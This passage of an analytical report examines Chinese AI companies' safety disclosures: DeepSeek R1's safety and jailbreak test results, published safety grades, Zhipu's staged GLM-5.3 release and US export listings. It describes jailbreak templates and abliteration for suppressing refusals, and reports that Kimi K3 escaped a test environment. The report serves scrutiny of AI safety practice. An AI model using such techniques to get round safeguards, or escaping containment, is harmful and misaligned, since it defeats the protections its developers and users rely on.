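DeepSeek also wrote its own safety test. It divided safety problems into 28 subcategories under four headings, wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each subcategory and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions in the two languages. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was unsafe, safe or a refusal. DeepSeek defines a safe answer as one that engages with the question and warns of the ethical risks, and considers such an answer better than a bare refusal.

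| Category | Questions | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Refused with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and prejudice | 320 | 19.7% | 9.1% | 17.2% |
| Illegal and criminal behaviour | 440 | 28.9% | 6.6% | 39.1% |
| Harmful behaviour | 200 | 32.5% | 13.0% | 29.0% |
| Moral and ethical issues | 160 | 16.9% | 6.9% | 13.1% |
| All questions | 1,120 | 25.2% | 8.5% | 27.3% |

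DeepSeek concluded that R1 handled questions about illegal and criminal behaviour "exceptionally well". This is true only of R1 with the filter, which did best in that category. Without it, R1 gave unsafe answers to more than a quarter of these questions, its second-worst result.

Over all 1,120 questions, R1 with the filter gave about 95 unsafe answers, against about 101 for o1 and 120 for Claude. The differences are too small to rank the three. People who checked a sample of GPT-4o's judgments for DeepSeek agreed with more than 95% of them, but even a 4% error rate would affect about 45 answers. GPT-4o itself gave about 246 unsafe answers, nearly as many as the 282 from R1 without the filter. The filter raised R1's refusal rate from 5.6% to 27.3%, compared with 3.6% for Claude and 50.4% for o1.

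DeepSeek then extended the test to 50 languages, with 9,330 questions in all. It gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. R1 scored 85.9% with the filter and 74.2% without it, compared with 88.3% for Claude and 75.2% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek described R1 without the filter as having "a moderate level of safety". But a system that refused every question would score 80%, more than GPT-4o or R1 without the filter. R1 had no glaring weakness in any particular language, scoring at least 60% in all 50, unlike GPT-4o and V3 without the filter.

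Chinese developers need a question bank for the mandatory content tests, so DeepSeek may have begun some of its evaluation work to meet that requirement. But the evaluation's headings don't simply copy the official list of risks, and Chinese law didn't require DeepSeek to publish the results.

### Jailbreaks, with one comparison in numbers

For its last test, DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and combined them at random with questions from its own set. A template is text that a user can wrap around almost any request, such as an instruction to play a character with no rules.

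| Model | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| V3 without filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

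When users put a harmful question to R1 inside one of these templates, a downloaded copy gives an unsafe answer 85.9% of the time, refuses 1.9% of the time and gives a safe answer 12.2% of the time. On DeepSeek's own service, which adds a filter, those rates are 4.3%, 87.3% and 8.4%. The filter therefore cuts unsafe answers by 95%, but it does so almost entirely by blocking responses, since the share of safe answers also falls.

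Cisco's test left open whether DeepSeek's training method had weakened R1's safeguards. Comparing R1 with V3 helps answer this, and the comparison is fairly good because DeepSeek built both from the same base model and trained them differently afterwards. Without the filter, V3 gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the jailbroken questions and R1 to 85.9%. Something in R1's later training, or something DeepSeek left out of it, made the model much easier to jailbreak, but the supplement does not isolate the cause.

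DeepSeek concluded more broadly that open-source models, including its own and Qwen, are more vulnerable to jailbreaks than closed ones because a local copy has no filter around it. Its figures support this for R1 but hardly for Qwen2.5, whose 29.7% is slightly better than GPT-4o's result and slightly worse than Claude's. DeepSeek reported results for other companies' models with whatever filters those companies use, so the Qwen figure may include some external protection. If it doesn't, a Chinese developer had already released an open-weight model that resisted these jailbreaks about as well as two leading American models. The weakness would then be specific to R1, and DeepSeek could have reduced it.

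In the last row, with the filter on, both R1 and V3 oddly gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbroken questions than to plain ones. Known jailbreak templates are probably easy to spot, since they tend to be long and full of telltale phrases, and the first of V3's 11 standards is to look out for this kind of manipulation. A new jailbreak without obvious keywords might get unsafe answers much more than 4.3% of the time.

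### Why the filter does not travel with the weights

A model's weights are a file of numbers that turn a prompt into an answer. The keyword list and V3's review are separate software on DeepSeek's computers, so they act only on conversations that pass through those computers. When someone runs R1 on their own machine, the prompt and the answer never reach DeepSeek, so DeepSeek can't check them or withdraw the answer.

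DeepSeek recommended that developers who offer services with R1 build a similar system, and it published the review instructions for them to adapt. A hospital that used R1 for a patient chatbot would have good reason to do this, although it would have to supply its own keyword list and run a second model to do the reviewing. The advice protects the public from the mistakes of well-meaning operators but not from deliberate misuse, because someone who downloaded R1 to get help with a crime would not install a filter.

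Safeguards trained into a model's weights stay with the model when someone downloads it. The gap between V3 and R1 shows that different training can more than halve the rate of unsafe answers, even without a filter. Retraining can remove these safeguards, but they would at least stop a casual user who copies a jailbreak from the internet. R1 had very little of this protection.

By the day the paper came out, users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, making it the most popular open-weight model there. Clark criticized DeepSeek's models for lacking the restraints that American companies apply. DeepSeek's own figures show that its service had comparable restraints, but that the version people downloaded had almost none against jailbreaks.

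### Risks that DeepSeek did not test

The safety report's five parts cover the filter, the public benchmarks, DeepSeek's own questions, the 50 languages and the jailbreaks. All the tests measure whether R1 produces text it should refuse to produce, and none tests for dangerous capabilities.

"Cyber crimes" is one of the 28 subcategories, with 20 questions in each language. The questions test whether R1 will give advice on hacking, but not whether the advice would work or whether R1 could find and exploit a weakness itself. DeepSeek had good reason to ask them, because R1 was much better at programming than V3. According to the supplement, R1's rating on Codeforces, a programming competition site, was 2,029, compared with 1,134 for V3. R1's rating put it ahead of 96.3% of human competitors.

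DeepSeek's safety evaluation has no subcategory for biological and chemical weapons. V3's instructions forbid advice on making "controlled biochemicals", but DeepSeek reported no test of R1's knowledge of pathogens or its ability to fix a failed laboratory procedure. R1 also scored higher than V3 on the chemistry part of MMLU-Pro, a demanding exam for AI models, with 89.8% against 80.1%. Better chemistry knowledge does not by itself make a model useful for building a weapon, but a rise of this size would lead a cautious developer to check.

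The safety evaluation also has no tests for loss of control, such as Shanghai AI Lab's tests of deception and self-replication. The supplement does have a short section on reward hacking, but it is under training details. DeepSeek did not report results from retraining R1 to be harmful, although it acknowledges at the start of the safety report that open-source release brings a risk of misuse.

DeepSeek may have done some of these tests privately, as the South China Morning Post's source claimed. If so, it published its tests of bias and lyrics but withheld the ones most relevant to the charge of recklessness. Anthropic's tests had suggested that R1's dangerous abilities were modest, so DeepSeek might have helped its case by releasing similar results.

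### How others received the paper

*Nature* welcomed the paper in an editorial and invited other companies to submit their models. The South China Morning Post reported that the editors complained that AI developers were "marking their own homework" by choosing benchmarks that flatter their models, and were publishing too little about risk. The editors considered DeepSeek's exchange with the reviewers an improvement on both counts. Their complaint was a fair description of the industry, though a journal has an interest in persuading companies to submit papers.

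Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told *Nature*'s news reporters that it set "a very welcome precedent". He argued that unless companies share much of this process publicly, it is very hard to tell whether their systems pose risks. He was praising the paper's openness and did not claim that R1 was safe. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said other companies should do the same. She told the South China Morning Post she hoped they would go beyond "technical reports" and "system cards" with few details. Her criticism also applies to American companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic describe the risks of new models in system cards.

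The review also helped DeepSeek respond to OpenAI researchers, who reportedly believed that it had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages containing many OpenAI-generated answers. According to Scientific American, Sun found this response as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication, and Tunstall thought the evidence favoured DeepSeek, although he couldn't be completely sure.

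People in China celebrated the news on social media and called DeepSeek the first LLM company to pass peer review, the technology site tech360.tv reported. The site also reported that R1 was "relatively unsafe" without external risk control. DeepSeek had used that phrase in the supplement for both R1 without the filter and OpenAI's GPT-4o, based on their answers to plain questions. R1's more alarming result came in the jailbreak test, where GPT-4o did far better.

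Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) also led with the finding that open-source models are especially vulnerable to attack. It called DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on its models' safety risks, and described Chinese companies as historically less open about such risks than American ones. DeepSeek therefore got both credit for candour and bad publicity from the same results, which other companies considering peer review would have noticed.

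Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* noted that AI companies rarely let outside scientists question their models in this way, but said the paper left some questions unanswered. A review in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* was more critical. The reviewer's *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* called R1 an impressive achievement, but said that DeepSeek had tested its safety only with static tests, had not disclosed its data sources and had not discussed who is accountable when the model causes harm.

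The objection to static tests is strong. DeepSeek drew its jailbreaks at random from a fixed collection, whereas a real attacker adjusts each attempt based on the last. Cisco's researchers had automated that process, and R1 complied with all 50 of their requests. The choice of test hardly matters for downloaded copies, which do badly either way (85.9% in DeepSeek's test and 100% in Cisco's). It matters more for the 4.3% that DeepSeek reported for its own service, because the paper reports no attacks adapted to the service's filter.

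The objection about data is partly right. DeepSeek gave more detail in the supplement than in the preprint, including the statement that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but it did not publish the training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* cites both this statement and another in which DeepSeek says it obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under signed agreements. Both can be true if the licensed data went into later stages of training, but readers can't tell what that data was. The safety report similarly describes DeepSeek's 1,120 questions without printing them, so another laboratory could not repeat the test from the description alone.

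### What followed

Zhu Xiaohu, who founded the Center for Safe AGI in Shanghai, thought the paper would become a template for other developers, as the release of R1 had. Fang Liang, a commentator cited by tech360.tv, thought it might encourage Chinese companies to be more open about safety, as long as they wanted to publish in world-leading journals. Neither the industry pledge nor Chinese law requires peer review, so the main reward for it is prestige, which a company can also win with benchmark scores alone. It remains an open question whether another Chinese developer went on to submit a model for review.

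Peer review is also too slow to work as a check before release. *Nature* published the paper seven months after DeepSeek submitted it and eight months after R1 came out. Meanwhile, DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May, so the scores it copied from HELM in April can only describe the original.

The results don't show how safe DeepSeek's later models are, including V4. R1 and V3 share a base model, yet one was more than twice as likely as the other to give an unsafe answer to a jailbroken question. If different training can change safety that much, each new model needs its own tests. The paper did not commit DeepSeek to running such tests, and it provides no evidence about whether V4 was tested in as much detail as R1. A safety framework of the kind promised in Seoul would have covered V4, because it applies to each new frontier model a company builds.

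## What Chinese companies disclosed when they released models

DeepSeek published its safety results for R1 eight months after it released the model. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that only 3.6% of the models released by nine leading Chinese companies had a published safety result of their own, and that about 1% had one by the day of release.

### The SemiAnalysis count

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Zhipu released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express.

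| Releases | Number | Share of all releases |
|---|---|---|
| All models in the count | 857 | 100% |
| With a safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| With such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| With no safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

That leaves 13 releases, which presumably came with safety statements too vague to count as results.

According to the Arabic news site Arab48, SemiAnalysis collected 741 models meant for products and 116 research models. It recorded each model's public release date and licence, and whether the weights were available. It then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results.

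The researchers counted a result if it gave a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count a company's statement that it had trained its model to be safe or had evaluated it. They also did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions.

### What the count can support

SemiAnalysis counted publications, so its figures can't show how many models the companies tested in private, a limit the researchers acknowledged. If the South China Morning Post's source was right that DeepSeek evaluates its models internally for frontier risks, those evaluations would be missing from the count.

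The choice of models also lowers the percentage. The 857 models average about 95 per company in less than six years, and no company builds that many frontier models in that time. Many must therefore be small, specialised or outdated models, for which few people would expect a separate report on biological weapons. The models from 2021 and 2022 also came out before any company had published a frontier safety framework.

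If a company releases a model in eight sizes on the same day and publishes a jailbreak test of only the largest, that counts as eight releases and one disclosure, or 12.5%, under the SemiAnalysis rules. Counting each size separately makes sense because a small model can be much easier to jailbreak than a large one from the same family. But it makes a company with many sizes look worse than a company with one, so SemiAnalysis warned readers not to turn the companies' percentages into a safety ranking.

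The headline figure could be much higher if the total included only models powerful enough to raise severe risks. If 100 of the 857 models met that condition, and all 31 results were about those models, the share would be 31%. The share with results at launch would still be at most 9%.

Reuters noted that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. American companies have published detailed safety reports for some major launches, but they also release minor models, so counting their releases under the same rules might also produce a low percentage. The 3.6% figure therefore can't show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones.

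Two other findings are less sensitive to the choice of models. Of the 31 results, 22 appeared only after launch. This matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall published weights if it later finds a serious problem. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Including small and old models doesn't affect that finding, and it concerns the kind of risk at issue in the recklessness charge. The standard is demanding, though, since a developer that published thorough cyber tests but nothing on biology would fail it.

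### Leading models compared

For the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute recorded what nine companies had published about dangerous-capability tests on one leading model each.

All five American developers had published tests for cyberattack risks and for biological or chemical risks. OpenAI, for instance, tested how well GPT-5.5 could troubleshoot experiments by asking three questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols, and compared the model with 12 scientists with doctorates. It treated the model as "High" in biological capability but below its "Critical" level. Meta reported that it couldn't rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack, and that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". xAI published less. It gave test scores for Grok 4.1 but did not assign the model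 a risk level.

The institute found nothing comparable from the Chinese companies. DeepSeek had published no biological, chemical or cyber risk tests for V4, nor had Alibaba for Qwen 3.5 Max. Zhipu released the version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety evaluations, but the institute found no details of how Zhipu tested it for biological or chemical risks. Zhipu did publish GLM-5's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find weaknesses in real software. The institute did not count this as a risk assessment because Zhipu had presented it as a measure of the model's skill.

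The French company Mistral had published nothing on either subject for Mistral Large 3. On this evidence, the divide was between American companies and the rest, not between China and the West. One model per company is a small sample, but these are the models for which a safety report matters most.

Part of the explanation is legal. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk by the time it releases a new frontier model. The institute found no binding national rule in China that addresses frontier risks or sets out how to assess them. A draft standard in Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons among the dangerous abilities of large models, but would require evaluation only of cyber risks. Law can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing system cards before the Californian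 law existed.

### What regulators and CAICT receive

Chinese regulators learn about models before the public can use them, but their registry is a poor guide to how developers tested any particular version. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, examined more than 6,000 records and found that the registry tracks families of models rather than individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, made when the company first filed, and only a few developers filed again when they updated their models. DeepSeek's entry therefore shows that the company registered a chatbot, but not that anyone tested R1.

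CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, offers companies another way to show they have tested their models. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, companies could register for tests in June and July 2026, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise the results. This would give outsiders better evidence than a company's own claims. But participation is voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could choose not to register.

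CAICT has also published selectively in the past. The ChinAI newsletter pointed out in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that CAICT's May 2025 benchmark update reported only on hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. All 15 models hallucinated more than 10% of the time. The benchmark had also covered "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", which are closer to the worry about loss of control, but the update gave no results for them.

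### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than disclosure at launch. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Institute staff collect public evidence on each indicator and add the companies' questionnaire answers.

A panel of outside experts then gives each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. They grade against fixed descriptions of good and bad practice rather than ranking the companies, and each expert decides how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. Each letter corresponds to a number, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domains for an overall score. A company gets the highest letter its score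 reaches. For example, xAI's 0.65 in July was an F because a D- starts at 0.7.

The index shares a weakness with the SemiAnalysis count. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently check companies' claims and has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, so a careful but secretive company would get a bad grade.

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing also concern the institute's own projects. They record whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 letter on superintelligence. Zhipu's grade in this domain was helped by its answering the July 2026 questionnaire, which DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer.

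The institute has tried to avoid judging Chinese companies by Western habits. It gives the panel a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain, and the panel includes Zeng Yi, a leading figure in CnAISDA.

### The grades in December 2025 and July 2026

The Future of Life Institute graded eight companies in December 2025 and added Mistral in July 2026.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
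|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Zhipu | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | n/a |

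Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* drew a conclusion about Chinese companies as a group that the December scores hardly support. Alibaba and DeepSeek came last, but Zhipu scored slightly higher than Meta, and the five companies below the top three were all within 0.19 points of each other. The article also reported that the reviewers commended China's binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting, which gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" on some indicators.

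By July, Meta had moved clearly ahead of the Chinese companies, having published a more detailed safety framework and done more internal and external testing. The three Chinese companies all fell, and the clearest common cause was risk assessment, the domain that covers tests of a company's current leading model. Zhipu dropped from a D+ to an F, and DeepSeek and Alibaba from a D to an F. The institute wrote that companies below Meta offered "little of substance to assess".

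DeepSeek's grades also fell in three other domains, from a D to an F in governance, from a C- to a D- in information sharing, and from a D+ to a D- in current harms, which is graded partly on safety benchmarks. Zhipu and Alibaba both rose to a C- in current harms. The reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results better than they had expected and praised it for disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

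Changes to the index may explain some of the decline. Two of the December reviewers did not return in July, one new reviewer joined, and the institute added indicators on military use and serious incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI also fell from a B to a C+ in risk assessment, so the panel may have marked more strictly. Alibaba's loss of 0.11 is too small to show a change in conduct. DeepSeek's loss of 0.55 is harder to explain this way, and it fits the lack of published risk tests for V4.

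The institute wrote that all three Chinese companies' ratings "largely" reflect China's regulatory environment and not "independent safety leadership". It called their reliance on government guidance for the most extreme risks "complete passivity". This is a reasonable criticism of a company that aims to build AI more capable than people. It is also a judgement about who should decide on safety, and a Chinese company could reply that its critics elsewhere ask governments to take the lead.

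### Zhipu's delayed release of GLM-5.3

When Zhipu staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

According to *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026), Zhipu disclosed that GLM-5.3 had the highest score on CyberGym, the benchmark the company had used to advertise GLM-5. On two tests of exploiting weaknesses, GLM-5.3 scored higher than the previous model but well below Anthropic's Mythos. Zhipu also said the model had found nearly 2,500 vulnerabilities in real software, and it opened a public ledger that records whether it has disclosed each one.

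Zhipu was open about how its safeguards work. On its own servers, a separate classifier and a monitor of the model's reasoning help detect harmful cyber activity. Neither comes with the weights, the same problem DeepSeek's filter had. For downloaded copies, Zhipu relies on training the model to refuse harmful requests while still helping with legitimate security work.

This training may not hold up against a determined user. In a technique called abliteration, a user finds and suppresses the patterns inside a model that are associated with refusing. It takes fairly little compute and no retraining. Zhipu did not say whether it would test a tampered copy before releasing the weights.

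The newsletter's author also criticised Zhipu for naming a date. A company that promises the weights in two weeks is less able to keep testing if it finds a problem. Still, two weeks was a long delay by Zhipu's standards. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimated that Zhipu probably takes days to release a finished model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Shorter delays help Chinese companies compete, but leave less time to run safety tests and write them up before launch.

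Inferential Gap's author knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had explicitly staged a release because of safety concerns. The author attributed Zhipu's new interest in safety to growing evidence of dangerous capabilities, worries about legal and reputational risk, and money from its stock-market listing, but did not list the Seoul Commitments as a reason. An independent tracker found no evidence that Zhipu had implemented any of the five areas of the commitments by the February 2025 deadline. Zhipu still used its signature to attract investors, telling them in its prospectus that it was the only Chinese AI company to have signed at the Seoul summit, while the framework it had promised was still missing.

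Investors were also part of the audience for Zhipu's largest safety pledge. In a letter to staff on 11 July 2026, its co-founder Tang Jie announced a plan to spend about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) on interpretability, research into how models work internally. At the time, Zhipu's shares were volatile and the company was holding a new share sale that raised about $4 billion. The spending was still only a plan in August 2026, but it would be much harder to fake than a signed commitment, and outsiders could check whether the company hires the researchers.

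GLM-5.2, the model before it, shows why outside tests matter. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported an evaluation that found Zhipu's model only a few months behind the best American ones in capability but far behind in safety.

### Moonshot, outside the pledge

Moonshot is a useful comparison because it builds leading open-weight models but signed neither the original industry pledge nor the Seoul Commitments. If the commitments made companies more careful or more open, Moonshot should appear less careful or less open than the signatories.

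There is some evidence that it does. Holistic AI, which sells tools for managing AI risks, tested several models against jailbreaks. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 resisted 42% of them, DeepSeek's model 87%, and MiniMax's M2 and Anthropic's Claude 100% each. DeepSeek and MiniMax had signed the pledge.

But Alibaba had signed too, and its QwQ-32B model resisted only 32% of the jailbreaks, fewer than Kimi K2. Another Alibaba model, Qwen 3 VL 32B, resisted 84%. The gap between the two Alibaba models was wider than the gap between Moonshot's and DeepSeek's models. How a developer trained a model seems to matter more than whether the developer had signed.

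Moonshot released the weights of its next major model, Kimi K3, 11 days after the model became available on its own services. Zhipu had planned a slightly longer wait of two weeks and told the public it was waiting because of its model's cyber abilities, but Moonshot gave no explicit safety reason. Outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot used the 11 days to test the model or only to prepare the files.

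Britain's AI Security Institute found in August 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment. Signing the industry pledge would not have required Moonshot to test for this, since the pledge mentions "uncontrollable elements" only as a subject for research. Concordia AI reported that Moonshot has since taken measures to curb cyber offence in Kimi. The company therefore acted on at least one severe risk without a public commitment to do so.

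### The companies' own accounts

DeepSeek says in a public document about its models and training that it runs safety evaluations and red-teaming and is developing internal systems to manage risk, according to Arab48. It uses specialised data to bring its models closer to human values, and automatic filters and human reviewers to deal with problems in its training data. It also admits that its models can produce false information and that it can't fully prevent this.

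SemiAnalysis would not count any of this as a disclosure, because it contains no result for a named model. It shows that DeepSeek has a process, but not whether V4 went through it or what DeepSeek found. Alibaba's account has the same limit. The Future of Life Institute reported that Alibaba splits its safety work between the team that builds the Qwen models and a company-wide security team. That is evidence of effort, but it doesn't show what either team would do if a model could help someone make a pathogen.

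Companies have some good reasons to keep results private. Detailed reports on biological tests could help an attacker, and a rival could learn from them. But a developer could publish the conclusion and a general description of the tests while withholding the dangerous details, as the American companies in the index do.

### Whether signatories disclosed more

Seven of the nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count had signed the industry pledge, while Moonshot and StepFun had not. The signatories' disclosure rate was probably below 10%. Even if they had published all 31 results, a rate of at least 10% would mean they made no more than 310 of the releases. Moonshot and StepFun, two start-ups, would then have made at least 547, which is implausible.

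This doesn't show whether the signatories did better or worse than Moonshot and StepFun. That would require each company's numbers, adjusted for how many minor models it released. Dangerous-capability tests are more important, and the two groups were no different there, because no major developer in either group had published a full set for a frontier text model.

Comparing the same companies before and after December 2024 would test the pledge better. SemiAnalysis recorded the release dates needed for this, but the published totals cover the whole period from 2021. Even if disclosure rose after the pledge, the rise would be hard to attribute to it, since models also became more capable and foreign criticism grew after R1.

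The pledge gave companies little reason to publish more at launch, because general statements like the summaries they sent to CAICT in 2025 are enough to satisfy it. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index gave companies without a safety framework a little credit for signing relevant commitments, but one reviewer called these commitments "generic and used only as a reference".

The two most substantial Chinese disclosures, DeepSeek's results for R1 and Zhipu's account of GLM-5.3, came from signatories of the pledge. But DeepSeek published its results in a paper that *Nature* had reviewed, and Zhipu explained its delay 20 months after signing, when its model had become good enough at hacking to worry the company.

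## How Western governments and AI companies treated the signatories

Zhipu advertised its Seoul signature to investors, so it evidently thought the signature had value. The US government gave Zhipu no visible credit for signing. In January 2025, eight months after the summit, it restricted exports to Zhipu for reasons unrelated to the safety of the company's models. American officials have since tested several Chinese models in much the same way, whether or not their developers had signed safety commitments.

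### Zhipu on the Entity List

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that the government believes act against American security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security added Zhipu and nine related companies to its Entity List on 16 January 2025. The only reason given in its notice in the Federal Register (2025) is that the companies advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". Officials would presume that any application for a licence to supply them should be denied. The notice names no research project or military customer, and it mentions neither the Seoul Commitments nor the industry pledge.

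The omission doesn't show that officials considered the commitments worthless. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list, based on whether an organisation is involved in activities contrary to American interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A company can test its models thoroughly for biological risks and still work for an army, and the Seoul commitments don't cover military customers. Zhipu could not have answered the allegation by publishing its missing safety framework.

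The committee can reward diplomacy, though. In the same notice, it removed three Indian nuclear organisations from the list, partly to support the energy cooperation that the leaders of India and the United States had agreed on. Zhipu had no such agreement behind it, since China had not adopted the Seoul summit's main political text. The committee also adds organisations by majority vote but removes them only unanimously, so getting off the list is harder than getting on.

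*China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact* (Zhang, 2025), published by the business news site Yicai, reported the company's reply. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would do little harm because the company already had the core technology it needed. It also claimed that it had always developed AI to the highest safety standards. The article cites no evidence for this claim and does not mention Seoul. Zhipu's framework was due less than four weeks later, and publishing it would have given the company something to cite in support of the claim.

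MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) attributed the listing to Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government and predicted that it would harm business confidence as well as cooperation. But three weeks after the American decision, the British government added 01.AI and MiniMax to the list of Seoul signatories and kept Zhipu on it.

### The Beijing Academy and safety exchanges

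In March 2025 the bureau listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that belongs to CnAISDA. BAAI mattered to safety diplomacy because it brought Chinese and foreign researchers together. Singer and colleagues report that when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a national AI safety institute at BAAI's June 2024 conference, several Chinese panellists welcomed it.

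The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accused BAAI of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". It also extended the licence requirement to certain products made outside the United States.

BAAI cited its safety work when it objected to being put on the US Entity List. Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, reported BAAI's argument that its research is open to the public and that it had taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety. According to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025), BAAI also described itself as a private non-profit institution and called the listing a "wrong decision without any factual basis". Singer and colleagues, however,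 describe it as government-backed. As with Zhipu, the safety work doesn't answer the accusation, because an institute can attend safety dialogues and also build models for the military.

The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicted that the decision would make it harder for countries to work together against AI's risks. Elmgren and colleagues point out that the Entity List doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but its exact limits are unclear on a technical subject like AI. A panel discussion is unlikely to cause trouble, but an American researcher who wants to send BAAI unpublished testing software would have to ask a lawyer and might decide the project isn't worth it.

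Some exchanges continued. The participant list of the Singapore Conference on AI, which SCAI (2025) published a month after the listing, includes both OpenAI's head of safety systems and the leader of safety research at Shanghai AI Lab, another CnAISDA member. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that AI safety contacts survived a political freeze that halted talks on climate and arms control. It gives three reasons: the two countries share the technical risks, no international body exists to assess them, and the researchers already know one another. But these examples don't involve BAAI, so they can't show that its listing did no harm.

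In March 2026, NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, published a handbook that appeared to bar every organisation in a broad US sanctions database. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), this would have excluded Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii, all of which had signed the industry pledge. The organisers reversed the rule after four days, apologised, and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. They had meant to exclude only people and groups on a list of drug traffickers and terrorists.

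Even after the reversal, the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential state-linked body, refused to count papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026 as academic achievements. Ren Mengye of New York University, the conference's communications chair the year before, told The Wire China that researchers worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. The listings can't be the only cause of the decline in collaboration, because joint Chinese and American AI research had peaked in 2019, according to a study of 1.4 million publications.

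### Removal as a goodwill gesture

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Chinese participants asked American visitors for removal from US blacklists more often than for anything else. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, reports that Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against designations they considered unjustified. Many of the people he met saw delisting as an easy way for Washington to show good faith. He does not report anyone offering a safety framework in return.

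Graylin also heard the complaint that US chip controls make Chinese models less safe, because labs short of computing power have less to spare for testing. The argument is convenient for companies that want more chips. A shortage of computing power can't explain every gap, since Cisco spent less than $50 on the jailbreak test that R1 failed completely. It is a more plausible reason for skipping long tests of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack.

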